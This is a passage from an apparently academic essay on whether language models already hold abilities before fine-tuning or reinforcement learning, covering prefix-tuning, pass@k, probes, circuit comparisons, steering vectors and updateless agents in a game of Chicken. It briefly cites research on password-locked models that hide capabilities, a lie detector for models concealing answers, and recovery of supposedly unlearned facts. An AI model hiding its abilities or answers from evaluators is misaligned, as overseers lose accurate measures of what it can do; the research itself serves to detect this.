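Researchers can also look at what a prompt can change inside a network. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the input at every attention layer. A soft prompt does this only at the first layer, so prefix-tuning is more powerful.

An attention head's output is a weighted average over positions, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head gives three input positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first position still gets twice as much as the second. In general, if a prefix of one vector takes a share *a* of the attention, then

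new weight = (1 − *a*) × old weight

new output = *a* × prefix value + (1 − *a*) × old output

The prefix value is the same for every input, although the share *a* can vary. The prefix can therefore push the head's output in a fixed direction, more strongly for some inputs than others, but it cannot make the head attend more to the second position than to the first. Fine-tuning can do this because it changes the weights the head uses to calculate attention.

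Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained one with a single attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, but a prefix of one vector reached 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

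They then trained a transformer on four tasks without indicating which one to do. The tasks were sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. After training, the model chose among the tasks at random. Adding a prefix made it do whichever task they wanted with 90% to 98% accuracy. The network apparently worked on all four tasks in parallel, and the prefix determined which result it used.

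With a prefix of ten vectors, a deeper transformer trained on the same four tasks also learned to combine two of them, sorting the digits and adding 1 to each with 93% accuracy. But it could not learn from a prefix to replace each digit with the number of times that digit appears, and its accuracy stayed at 1%.

In a four-layer transformer, low-rank adaptation learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%, so a lack of trainable parameters does not explain the failure. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but are unlikely to add a completely new one. They apply the same reasoning to ordinary prompts and cite a 2023 finding by Kossen and colleagues that examples in a prompt cannot override skills from pretraining.

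The conclusion depends on equations that hold exactly within one layer when the input to that layer stays the same. A prefix in the first layer changes the second layer's input, and so can change where that layer attends, although less freely than fine-tuning can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change the attention patterns of large language models considerably, especially when the prefix is long relative to the input. It concludes that some other limitation explains why prefix-tuning performs poorly on these models.

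The network must also be ordinary. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single trained vector works as a lookup table and can specify any response to each possible one-token input. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai proved that soft prompts can do something similar even on random networks.

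Success with a short prefix on an ordinary network is fair evidence that the prefix selected an ability the model already had, but a long prefix may contain the solution itself. Failure is harder to interpret. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails, the model probably lacks a necessary skill. But the soft prompts that Genewein and colleagues trained failed on a mixture of two coins, even though pretraining had covered both coins.

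### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so its answers to the same question vary. Asking many times may reveal an ability that a single answer might not show. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

Researchers usually estimate it from a larger number of samples. If *c* of *n* answers to a problem are correct, the estimated chance that a random selection of *k* includes a correct one is

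pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice. Its pass@1 is 20%. Of the 252 ways to choose five answers, 56 include no correct one, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or about 78%.

The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts, *k*, grows. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while a second has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the first model's expected score is 5% and the second's is 54%. With 100 attempts, the expected scores are 99.4% and 60%.

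### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

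In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

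Training greatly raised the model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses explain some successes at large *k*. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning and read the model's solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had answered seven of these. One case was unclear, but the model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the other six. Results in programming were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests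 by chance.

They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways to reason. One likely reason is that the algorithm can reward only solutions the model tries. In this experiment, the model sampled eight answers to each problem at a time. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts has a less than 1% chance of being among them. Distillation does not have this limit, because another model writes the solutions. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every *k* shown.

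The results have exceptions. After 150 training steps, the trained model's pass@256 on MATH500 was 97.2%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not. A fall in pass@256 does not prove that the trained model has lost an ability, since the model may only have become less likely to try some approaches.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reached the opposite conclusion after training models with reinforcement learning for much longer. These models beat the base models across a wide range of *k*, including on tasks where the base models failed regardless of the number of attempts. The size of the gain depended on how long training lasted and how well the base model could already do the task.

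The two studies may both be right about the training they examined. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would take a model past its base, and *ProRL* is evidence that it can. ProRL's training was long, however, so the result does not show that a light change, such as a short run, can do the same. NVIDIA, which developed ProRL, has since introduced a successor, BroRL, to overcome the plateaus that such training reaches. The dispute continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which argues that the choice and order of problems can take a model beyond its base.

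### A threshold for possibility

A claim that a model fails "however many attempts" it gets can cover only the attempts the researchers made. If a model fails 256 times out of 256, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, in which case it would succeed with enough further attempts.

Li and Liu's warning about nonzero probabilities applies here too. As Yue and colleagues note, even a program that chose tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10⁹⁴ attempts on average to write a particular 20-token solution. Similarly, *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. If the mere possibility of a correct output were enough for awareness, every model would be aware of everything, so the idea is useful only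 with a threshold.

The threshold cannot be a minimum probability for one particular answer. A model that assigns a probability of 80% to each token in a 1,000-token answer assigns the whole answer a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, even though it may write answers of that kind all the time. Pass@k avoids this problem by counting all correct answers together. But any choice of *k* is partly arbitrary, as are the budgets that Li and Liu propose.

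A less arbitrary test compares how often a network gives the correct answer with how often it gives similar wrong ones. Suppose a network is asked for 25 + 16 in base 8 and prints the correct answer, 43, in 2% of its answers. If it prints 42 and 44 just as often, 43 is probably noise around the decimal answer, 41. If it prints 43 much more often than 42 or 44, and gives the base-8 answer more often than the base-7 and base-9 answers on hundreds of other sums, it is distinguishing the base-8 rule from the other two, which would be evidence of awareness even at a success rate of 2%.

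Pass@k also relies on a checker outside the model. If a model gives one correct answer in 1,000 and cannot tell which one it is, a researcher with an answer key can find it, but the model cannot act on it. A high pass@k is therefore not enough for awareness on Steele and Stefánsson's definition. The evidence for awareness would be stronger if the model could pick out the correct answer when shown all 1,000.

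### New abilities from combinations of old ones

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by combining existing ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 40 with (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), or 30 with 3 × (5 + (7 − 2)). The first expression joins two separate halves, while the second nests each step inside another.

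After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than the training puzzles had, using expression structures that were also absent from training. They learned balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on those nested to the right. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k misses this kind of learning because it records only whether a model succeeds, not how it builds the solution.

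*OMEGA* (2025) reports less success in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Training made no difference on problems that required both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. In most cases, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.

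Training directly on combinations works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Models trained on these pairs were then tested on chains of three problems, against models trained on ordinary problems:

| Model size | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
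| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains on chains longer than any in training, but a model could achieve them by becoming more reliable, without learning any new skill. If a model solves each of three problems 74% of the time, it completes the chain about 40% of the time. Raising the rate for each problem to 88.5% raises the rate for the chain to 69%, which matches the result for the smallest model. The figures are also averages over eight attempts, so they do not show whether the other models would have caught up at large *k*.

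A model can also fail to combine skills it has. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks and of a task that combines them, and found that success depended on recognising the combination and matching each skill to the right step. A few more examples might enable a model to do the combined task by making that match clearer, without improving the separate skills.

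A hypothesis space is closed under combination if it contains every combination of its elements. Steele and Stefánsson assume this for propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not", but skills combine in other ways. A model with 100 skills could form 10,000 chains of two and a million chains of three. If the model's hypothesis space is closed, it was already aware of all these chains, and training only made some of them more likely. Otherwise, training on a combination can make the model aware of a new possibility.

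The space becomes too large if skills can be chained without limit. A few simple operations, such as copying a symbol, comparing two symbols and repeating a step until some condition holds, are enough to build any computer program. A model with these skills would then be aware of every algorithm, and awareness would be as easy to achieve as representability. Limiting the chain's length would prevent this, but the Countdown results suggest that length is not the only thing that matters, since some structures were harder for models than others of the same depth.

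Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same combination. Before prefix-tuning, Petrov and colleagues' deeper transformer never both sorted the digits and added 1, so repeated sampling would have suggested that it lacked the combination. Prefix-tuning then raised accuracy to 93% without changing any weights. The transformer could clearly already sort and add 1 separately. But ten trained vectors in each of its 40 layers could easily hold the instruction to do one after the other, so the prefix may have supplied the combination.

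## Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural tests often cannot show whether a network had an ability in finished form or only the parts for it. Researchers can look for more direct evidence in the network's internal activity, which consists of a vector for each token at each layer. They have three main tools:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from these vectors, such as the base-8 sum in a network that prints the decimal one.
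- An intervention changes the vectors while the network runs, to test whether the output changes too. Researchers can add a fixed vector (steering), copy in activity from another run (patching) or remove part of the activity (ablation).
- A circuit comparison identifies the components that do a task before fine-tuning and checks whether the same ones do it afterwards.

### Probes and control tasks

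A probe is trained, so it may learn the task from its own training data instead of reading an answer the network has already computed. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen part of speech. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

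| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest could have memorised most of what it needed, so simple probes are safer.

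Even a linear probe can do some arithmetic, however. Suppose a network adds only in decimal, and its activity represents the size of each digit along some direction. A linear probe can add the two last digits and check whether the total reaches eight, so it would correctly report when to carry in base 8 even though the network has no base-8 procedure. A control with random labels would not expose this. A better control would be to train similar probes to report carrying at seven and at nine. If they did as well, eight would have no special status in the network.

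*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies a model's activity during written reasoning into runs where it answers directly, and trains probes to predict which copies will produce the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. To rule this out, the study trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat these controls.

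### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for facts that models do not express. They put about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who made a vehicle, to three models with seven to nine billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They scored the answers using either the model's output probabilities or a linear probe of its activity. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured how often the right answer scored higher.

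One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 was more likely to write the right answer in three of those pairs, while the probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight. Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on outputs, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

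On about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would have suggested that the model lacked these facts. The probe was trained on other questions, so it cannot have supplied them. But the researchers supplied the right answer as a candidate, much as Socrates supplied the diagonals. The model may have encoded enough to tell the right answer from the wrong ones without being able to consider it unprompted. In that case, by Steele and Stefánsson's definition, it was unaware of the answer until someone mentioned it.

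Other results suggest that less knowledge is hidden than probes imply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a Qwen model with 600 million parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. The model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time.

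The outputs therefore already contained most of the information, but every score fell on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold by a single fitted number raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples moved the average score from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less. This is unusually direct evidence that the examples mainly corrected a bias towards "yes" in a model that could already tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

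Villuri and colleagues also checked that their probes do not find hidden answers in every case. When the model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, both the probe and the output scores were close to chance. In an eight-billion-parameter model on the logic task, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point.

A biased threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because shifting the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount doesn't change their order. Surface features are a more serious concern. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues added correct answers from a database, while the wrong answers came from the model, so differences in wording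 might account for part of the probe's success. However, the probe was trained only on answers that the model wrote.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adds a control with facts the models do not know. The method presents a model with a question and several candidate answers, then uses the model's internal activity to identify the one it treats as correct. It picked the right answer 70% to 87% of the time for known facts and 28% to 40% for unknown ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed high when a model was hiding an answer, but fell to the level of unknown facts after unlearning.

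The model may still have the knowledge despite that fall. Deeb and Roger recovered most supposedly unlearned facts by fine-tuning on other facts, so a fact can remain in the weights when the model no longer retrieves it. Fine-tuning could then recover the fact even though a probe of the model's activations might not detect it.

### Information that a network does not use

A probe can find information that a network has computed but does not use, and it can miss information that the network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but patching those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

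*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap. It divides a model's activity into many features and compares those a probe uses with those the model uses. Ablating features that both use changed the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe uses. Researchers therefore need to intervene on a network to show that it can use the information a probe reads.

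### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small networks whose earlier abilities they knew. They pretrained networks to count letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*. Networks that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining did well only on strings with this pattern, so they had apparently learned to count the *a*'s and add one.

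When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability to count *a*. Linear probes could still recover the number of *a*'s. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper around an intact ability. Networks that had counted *b* more often in pretraining learned to count it properly, even when most of the fine-tuning strings followed the pattern. The same examples therefore produced different abilities depending on what a network had learned earlier.

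Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. One of these models still put twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining contained none. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. This gap suggests that an ability can survive fine-tuning that removes nearly every sign of it.

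*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in Llama-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each model was given sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", covering seven boxes, and had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and the two fine-tuned versions were right 82% of the time.

In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough to do the task. When Prakash and colleagues switched off all the other heads by fixing them at their average activity, accuracy stayed at 66%. With the same 72 heads, accuracy was 72% and 73% in the two arithmetic models, while with random sets of heads it was almost zero. Patching showed that the heads also had the same roles in these models, with some finding the position of the right object and others retrieving its name.

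Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism, but the original heads account for less than half of the 16-point gain. The arithmetic models needed more heads to reach full accuracy, with about 175 in their circuits. The extra heads seem to do the same jobs as the old ones, so they may strengthen the mechanism without changing it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this reading because it finds that circuits made of different components can perform the same computation, so new components don't prove that the procedure is new.

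Prakash and colleagues also copied the activity of the fetching heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to match that of the fine-tuned models. This shows where the improvement occurs, but not that Llama-7B already had the improved ability, because the fine-tuned models computed the copied activity. Llama-7B also already performed far better than the 14% expected by chance, so fine-tuning improved an existing ability rather than producing a new one.

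Later studies mostly agree that post-training reuses mechanisms the model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that post-training tunes a mechanism from pretraining that controls how a model responds to cues. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) follows models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learn noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. The models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt, and the study found no new abstract concepts. However, it looked for only seven concepts, at selected layers, and could have missed one that a model built temporarily while writing out its reasoning.

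### Steering base models towards reasoning

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the origins of backtracking, in which a model writes "Wait" or "Hmm" and tries another approach. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with a version fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek R1. They gave both models the same written solutions to read, recorded each model's activity roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, and subtracted its average activity to get a steering vector for each model.

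The base model's vector made the fine-tuned model backtrack about as much as the fine-tuned model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently encoded something that often precedes backtracking, perhaps a sign of doubt or error, but only fine-tuning connected it to a change of approach. In terms of the four grades, one component of the ability was encoded before fine-tuning, but the whole ability was only reachable.

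The vector is also only part of the mechanism. It is often active when no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Even random noise made the fine-tuned model write "Wait" more often, though the vector had a much larger effect.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's performance they could get by steering its base model. They grouped each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each kind. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add. The table shows results on MATH500 for four of the nine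 pairs of base and reasoning models.

| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

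Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, so the gains depended on the vectors' directions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have missed some of what the distilled models could do.

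A steered base model might also get the ability from the reasoning model, in two ways. The vectors were trained to predict the reasoning model's tokens, so they may contain something the base model lacked. The reasoning model also guides every solution as the base model writes it. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens, about 5% to 12% for the models trained by reinforcement learning, cannot convey enough information to produce correct answers.

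Counting bits does not support that argument. In a 500-token solution with 60 steered tokens, choosing one of 15 vectors each time takes about 234 bits, and choosing where to steer takes about 260 more. An answer between 0 and 999 takes only 10 bits. The vectors would be an awkward way to encode answers, but steering could help more simply, because each time it starts, it signals that the stronger model would choose a different next token from the base model. When Venhoff and colleagues steered at random positions instead, the share of the gap they closed fell from about 77% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than without steering. The base models could probably perform many of the steps, but they depended on the reasoning model to determine when to use them.

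A much smaller intervention avoids this problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as a version trained by reinforcement learning if researchers choose the first two tokens of each answer. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be specified in about 31 bits. A fixed opening cannot contain the answers to many different problems, and the model gets no further guidance after it. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from strengthening one internal feature at the first generated token.

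*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that gains from steering do not show that a feature represents reasoning, since inserting a word such as "Wait" can also raise scores. In its experiments, strengthening three supposed reasoning features in a Gemma model lowered the model's scores or left them unchanged. But this objection is about what the feature represents. If an arbitrary trigger too small to contain a method of reasoning makes a model reason well, the model must have had most of the method already.

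Trained steering vectors, by contrast, can hold new content. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trains a single vector to make a language model reproduce the outputs of a random network, which no model could have learned in pretraining. The vector explained 39% of the variation in the outputs on the kind of input it was trained on, but only 11% on inputs between the training values, where a straight line did better. Testing a vector on new kinds of input can therefore reveal some imported content, though not all of it.

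Researchers can take vectors directly from a base model's activity, as Ward and colleagues did, so that training adds no content. But such vectors are often weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares trained and extracted vectors on nine behaviours in 18 models. The trained vectors averaged 0.68 and the best extracted ones 0.17, although the two were almost equal at making models write bullet points. Some of the difference may come from content that training added, and some from crude extraction methods. Failure to steer a model with an extracted vector is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

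### Abilities that form before prompts reveal them

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed an ability from before it existed. They trained small image generators to draw circles of a requested colour and size, using large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were absent from training. At intervals during training, they tested each network in three ways:

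- They described the circle in the usual format.
- They exaggerated the colour in the description.
- They adjusted the network's internal activity by adding or subtracting vectors for colour and size.

The exaggerated descriptions and the internal interventions began to work after about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary descriptions began to work after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never did in others. In the runs where they never worked, a test that used only ordinary descriptions would have missed the ability.

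None of the methods worked on the same network earlier in training, so the interventions cannot have supplied the ability. Most steering experiments lack this control. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that processes descriptions and put it into earlier versions. This worked only from about the point in training when the other interventions began to work. The last stage of training seems mainly to have connected ordinary descriptions to an ability that had already formed.

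The experiment also illustrates de Canson's view of awareness growth. Before the turning point, a network asked for a small blue circle drew something closer to a kind it had seen, as if it could not vary size and colour separately. Afterwards it could distinguish the new combination from the old ones, even if it did not yet draw that combination when given an ordinary description.

The circles are a very simple case, but Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs of celebrities. One generator never learned to produce women wearing hats from ordinary prompts during two million training steps, but internal interventions could make it produce them after about 500,000. Nobody has shown that abilities in large language models form in the same way.

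### Why intervention is stronger evidence than reading

A successful probe is often weak evidence because probes can also succeed on networks that lack the ability. For example, the digits of an addition problem determine its base-8 answer, so a powerful enough probe can work out the answer from any activity that preserves the digits, even if the network cannot. An intervention is stronger evidence if the same change produces right answers to many different questions, as in Le and colleagues' steering of password-locked models, because the change itself cannot contain all those answers. This advantage disappears if researchers tailor the change to each question or train content into it.

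By this standard, Park and colleagues' image generators give the best evidence of an encoded ability, because small interventions worked and an earlier version of the same network failed. The ability to judge logical conclusions in Villuri and colleagues' study was also encoded, since moving one threshold made most answers correct. The facts in Gekhman and colleagues' study were probably encoded, but no intervention tested whether the models could use them. The base models in the steering studies encoded some reasoning steps. The full performance of the reasoning models was reachable rather than encoded, except perhaps where a two-token opening produced it.

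A similar experiment could settle the base-8 case. A researcher would record the base model's activity as it reads passages about octal numbers that contain no worked sums, then subtract its activity on similar passages about decimal numbers. The researcher would add the resulting vector to the model's activity while it answers ordinary sums. If the model then printed 43 for 25 + 16, and gave the right base-8 answers to hundreds of other sums, it would almost certainly have encoded the procedure before any fine-tuning. A vector made the same way from passages about base 7 should make it print 44. If both vectors worked, and both failed on a model pretrained without any text about other bases, the first model would be able to distinguish the two rules as well as follow them.

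## What the answer changes for an agent committed to a policy

For most agents, it matters little whether they were aware of a possibility earlier, because they can take it into account from now on. It matters more for an updateless agent, which keeps to the policy that was best according to its prior. If that prior included the possibility, the policy already allows for it; otherwise, the agent may have to change the prior and perhaps the policy too. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the game of Chicken.

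### Chicken with a predictor

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). For Alice, a crash is worth −10, swerving while the other driver dares is worth −1, and daring while he swerves is worth 0. Alice sees his move before she makes hers, but he can predict her whole policy perfectly and chooses his best reply to it.

If Alice waits to see the other player's move before deciding, she will swerve whenever he dares, because −1 is better than −10. He foresees this and dares. If she is committed to daring whatever he does, he foresees that and swerves, which improves her result from −1 to 0, provided she would really carry out the commitment.

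It fails against what Macé and colleagues call a crazy predictor, who dares whatever her policy is. He need not be irrational. For example, he may have made a commitment of his own, based on a view of fairness that Alice has never considered. If *p* is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth

0 × (1 − *p*) + (−10) × *p* = −10*p*

A policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1 against either type of predictor, because a normal predictor foresees the swerve and dares. Swerving is therefore better when *p* is above 1/10.

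| Prior probability of a crazy predictor | Always daring | Swerving when he dares | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Dare |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Dare |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 | Equal |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

If the probability that the other driver is a crazy predictor is 0.05, an updateless Alice dares even after she sees him dare. She then knows that he is crazy, since a normal predictor would have swerved, and they crash. Over 20 games, one of them against a crazy predictor, she loses 10 in total with this policy and would lose 20 by swerving. She cannot make an exception for the crazy predictor, because the normal ones would foresee the exception and dare too.

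Agents may make such commitments before they have thought things through. Macé and colleagues cite Kokotajlo (2019), who argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that whoever commits first in the game of Chicken wins, so agents have a reason to commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise.

### Revising a commitment

Suppose that Alice commits to daring without ever having thought of crazy predictors. She expects the other driver to swerve, but he dares, and only then does it occur to her that he might be crazy. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways for an updateless agent to respond:

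- A **closed-minded** agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan. This can leave it without guidance, for instance if it discovers a rule that forbids the action it had planned.
- An **open-minded** agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that was best by that prior.

Open-minded revision is different from updating on evidence. If Alice updated on the other driver's move, she would swerve whatever her prior, and the commitment would be worthless. An open-minded Alice adds crazy predictors to her prior but does not count his move as evidence of his type. If she decides the prior should have been 0.05, she still dares.

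Her choice therefore depends on how she sets the new prior. Reverse Bayesianism does not help, because it leaves the probability of a new possibility open. If she divides her probability equally between the two types, *p* is one half and she should swerve. Macé and colleagues offer this equal split as an unrealistic example. They suggest she might instead consider how such drivers come about, for example whether evolution could have produced a taste for crashing.

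A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded agent. If he foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, he will dare. She then gets −1, when a closed-minded agent would have got 0 against the same opponent. Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-mindedness:

- The **ex-ante optimal** version always follows the best policy by the revised prior, among those consistent with what the agent has already done.
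- The **unexploitable** version does the same, unless the revision would let a rival profit in this way. In that case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before.

The two versions conflict whenever the revised prior is above 1/10. At a prior of one half, keeping the old plan raises Alice's payoff by 1 against a normal predictor but lowers it by 9 against a crazy one. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. By her revised prior, Alice would have chosen to swerve even if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, and a normal predictor would have dared then too.

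This defence is weaker if rivals can influence what the revised prior contains. A rival might commit to a strange strategy only so that others become aware of it, give it some probability and yield. Agents would then compete to shape each other's awareness rather than to commit first.

Alice could try to prepare by reserving some probability for kinds of predictor she has not thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows it is unaware of something but cannot assign probabilities to the models it is missing. Instead, the agent estimates how likely each action is to produce a surprise and how valuable the discovery would be. Such estimates might make Alice slower to commit, but once crazy predictors have occurred to her, she still has to decide whether to revise the prior behind her commitment.

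### How much an updateless agent should learn

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that agents following updateless decision theory (UDT) need to revise more than this. Its first example is a repeated bet with Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably. Omega tossed a fair coin once and it landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100 every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 in each week that it predicted you would pay after tails.

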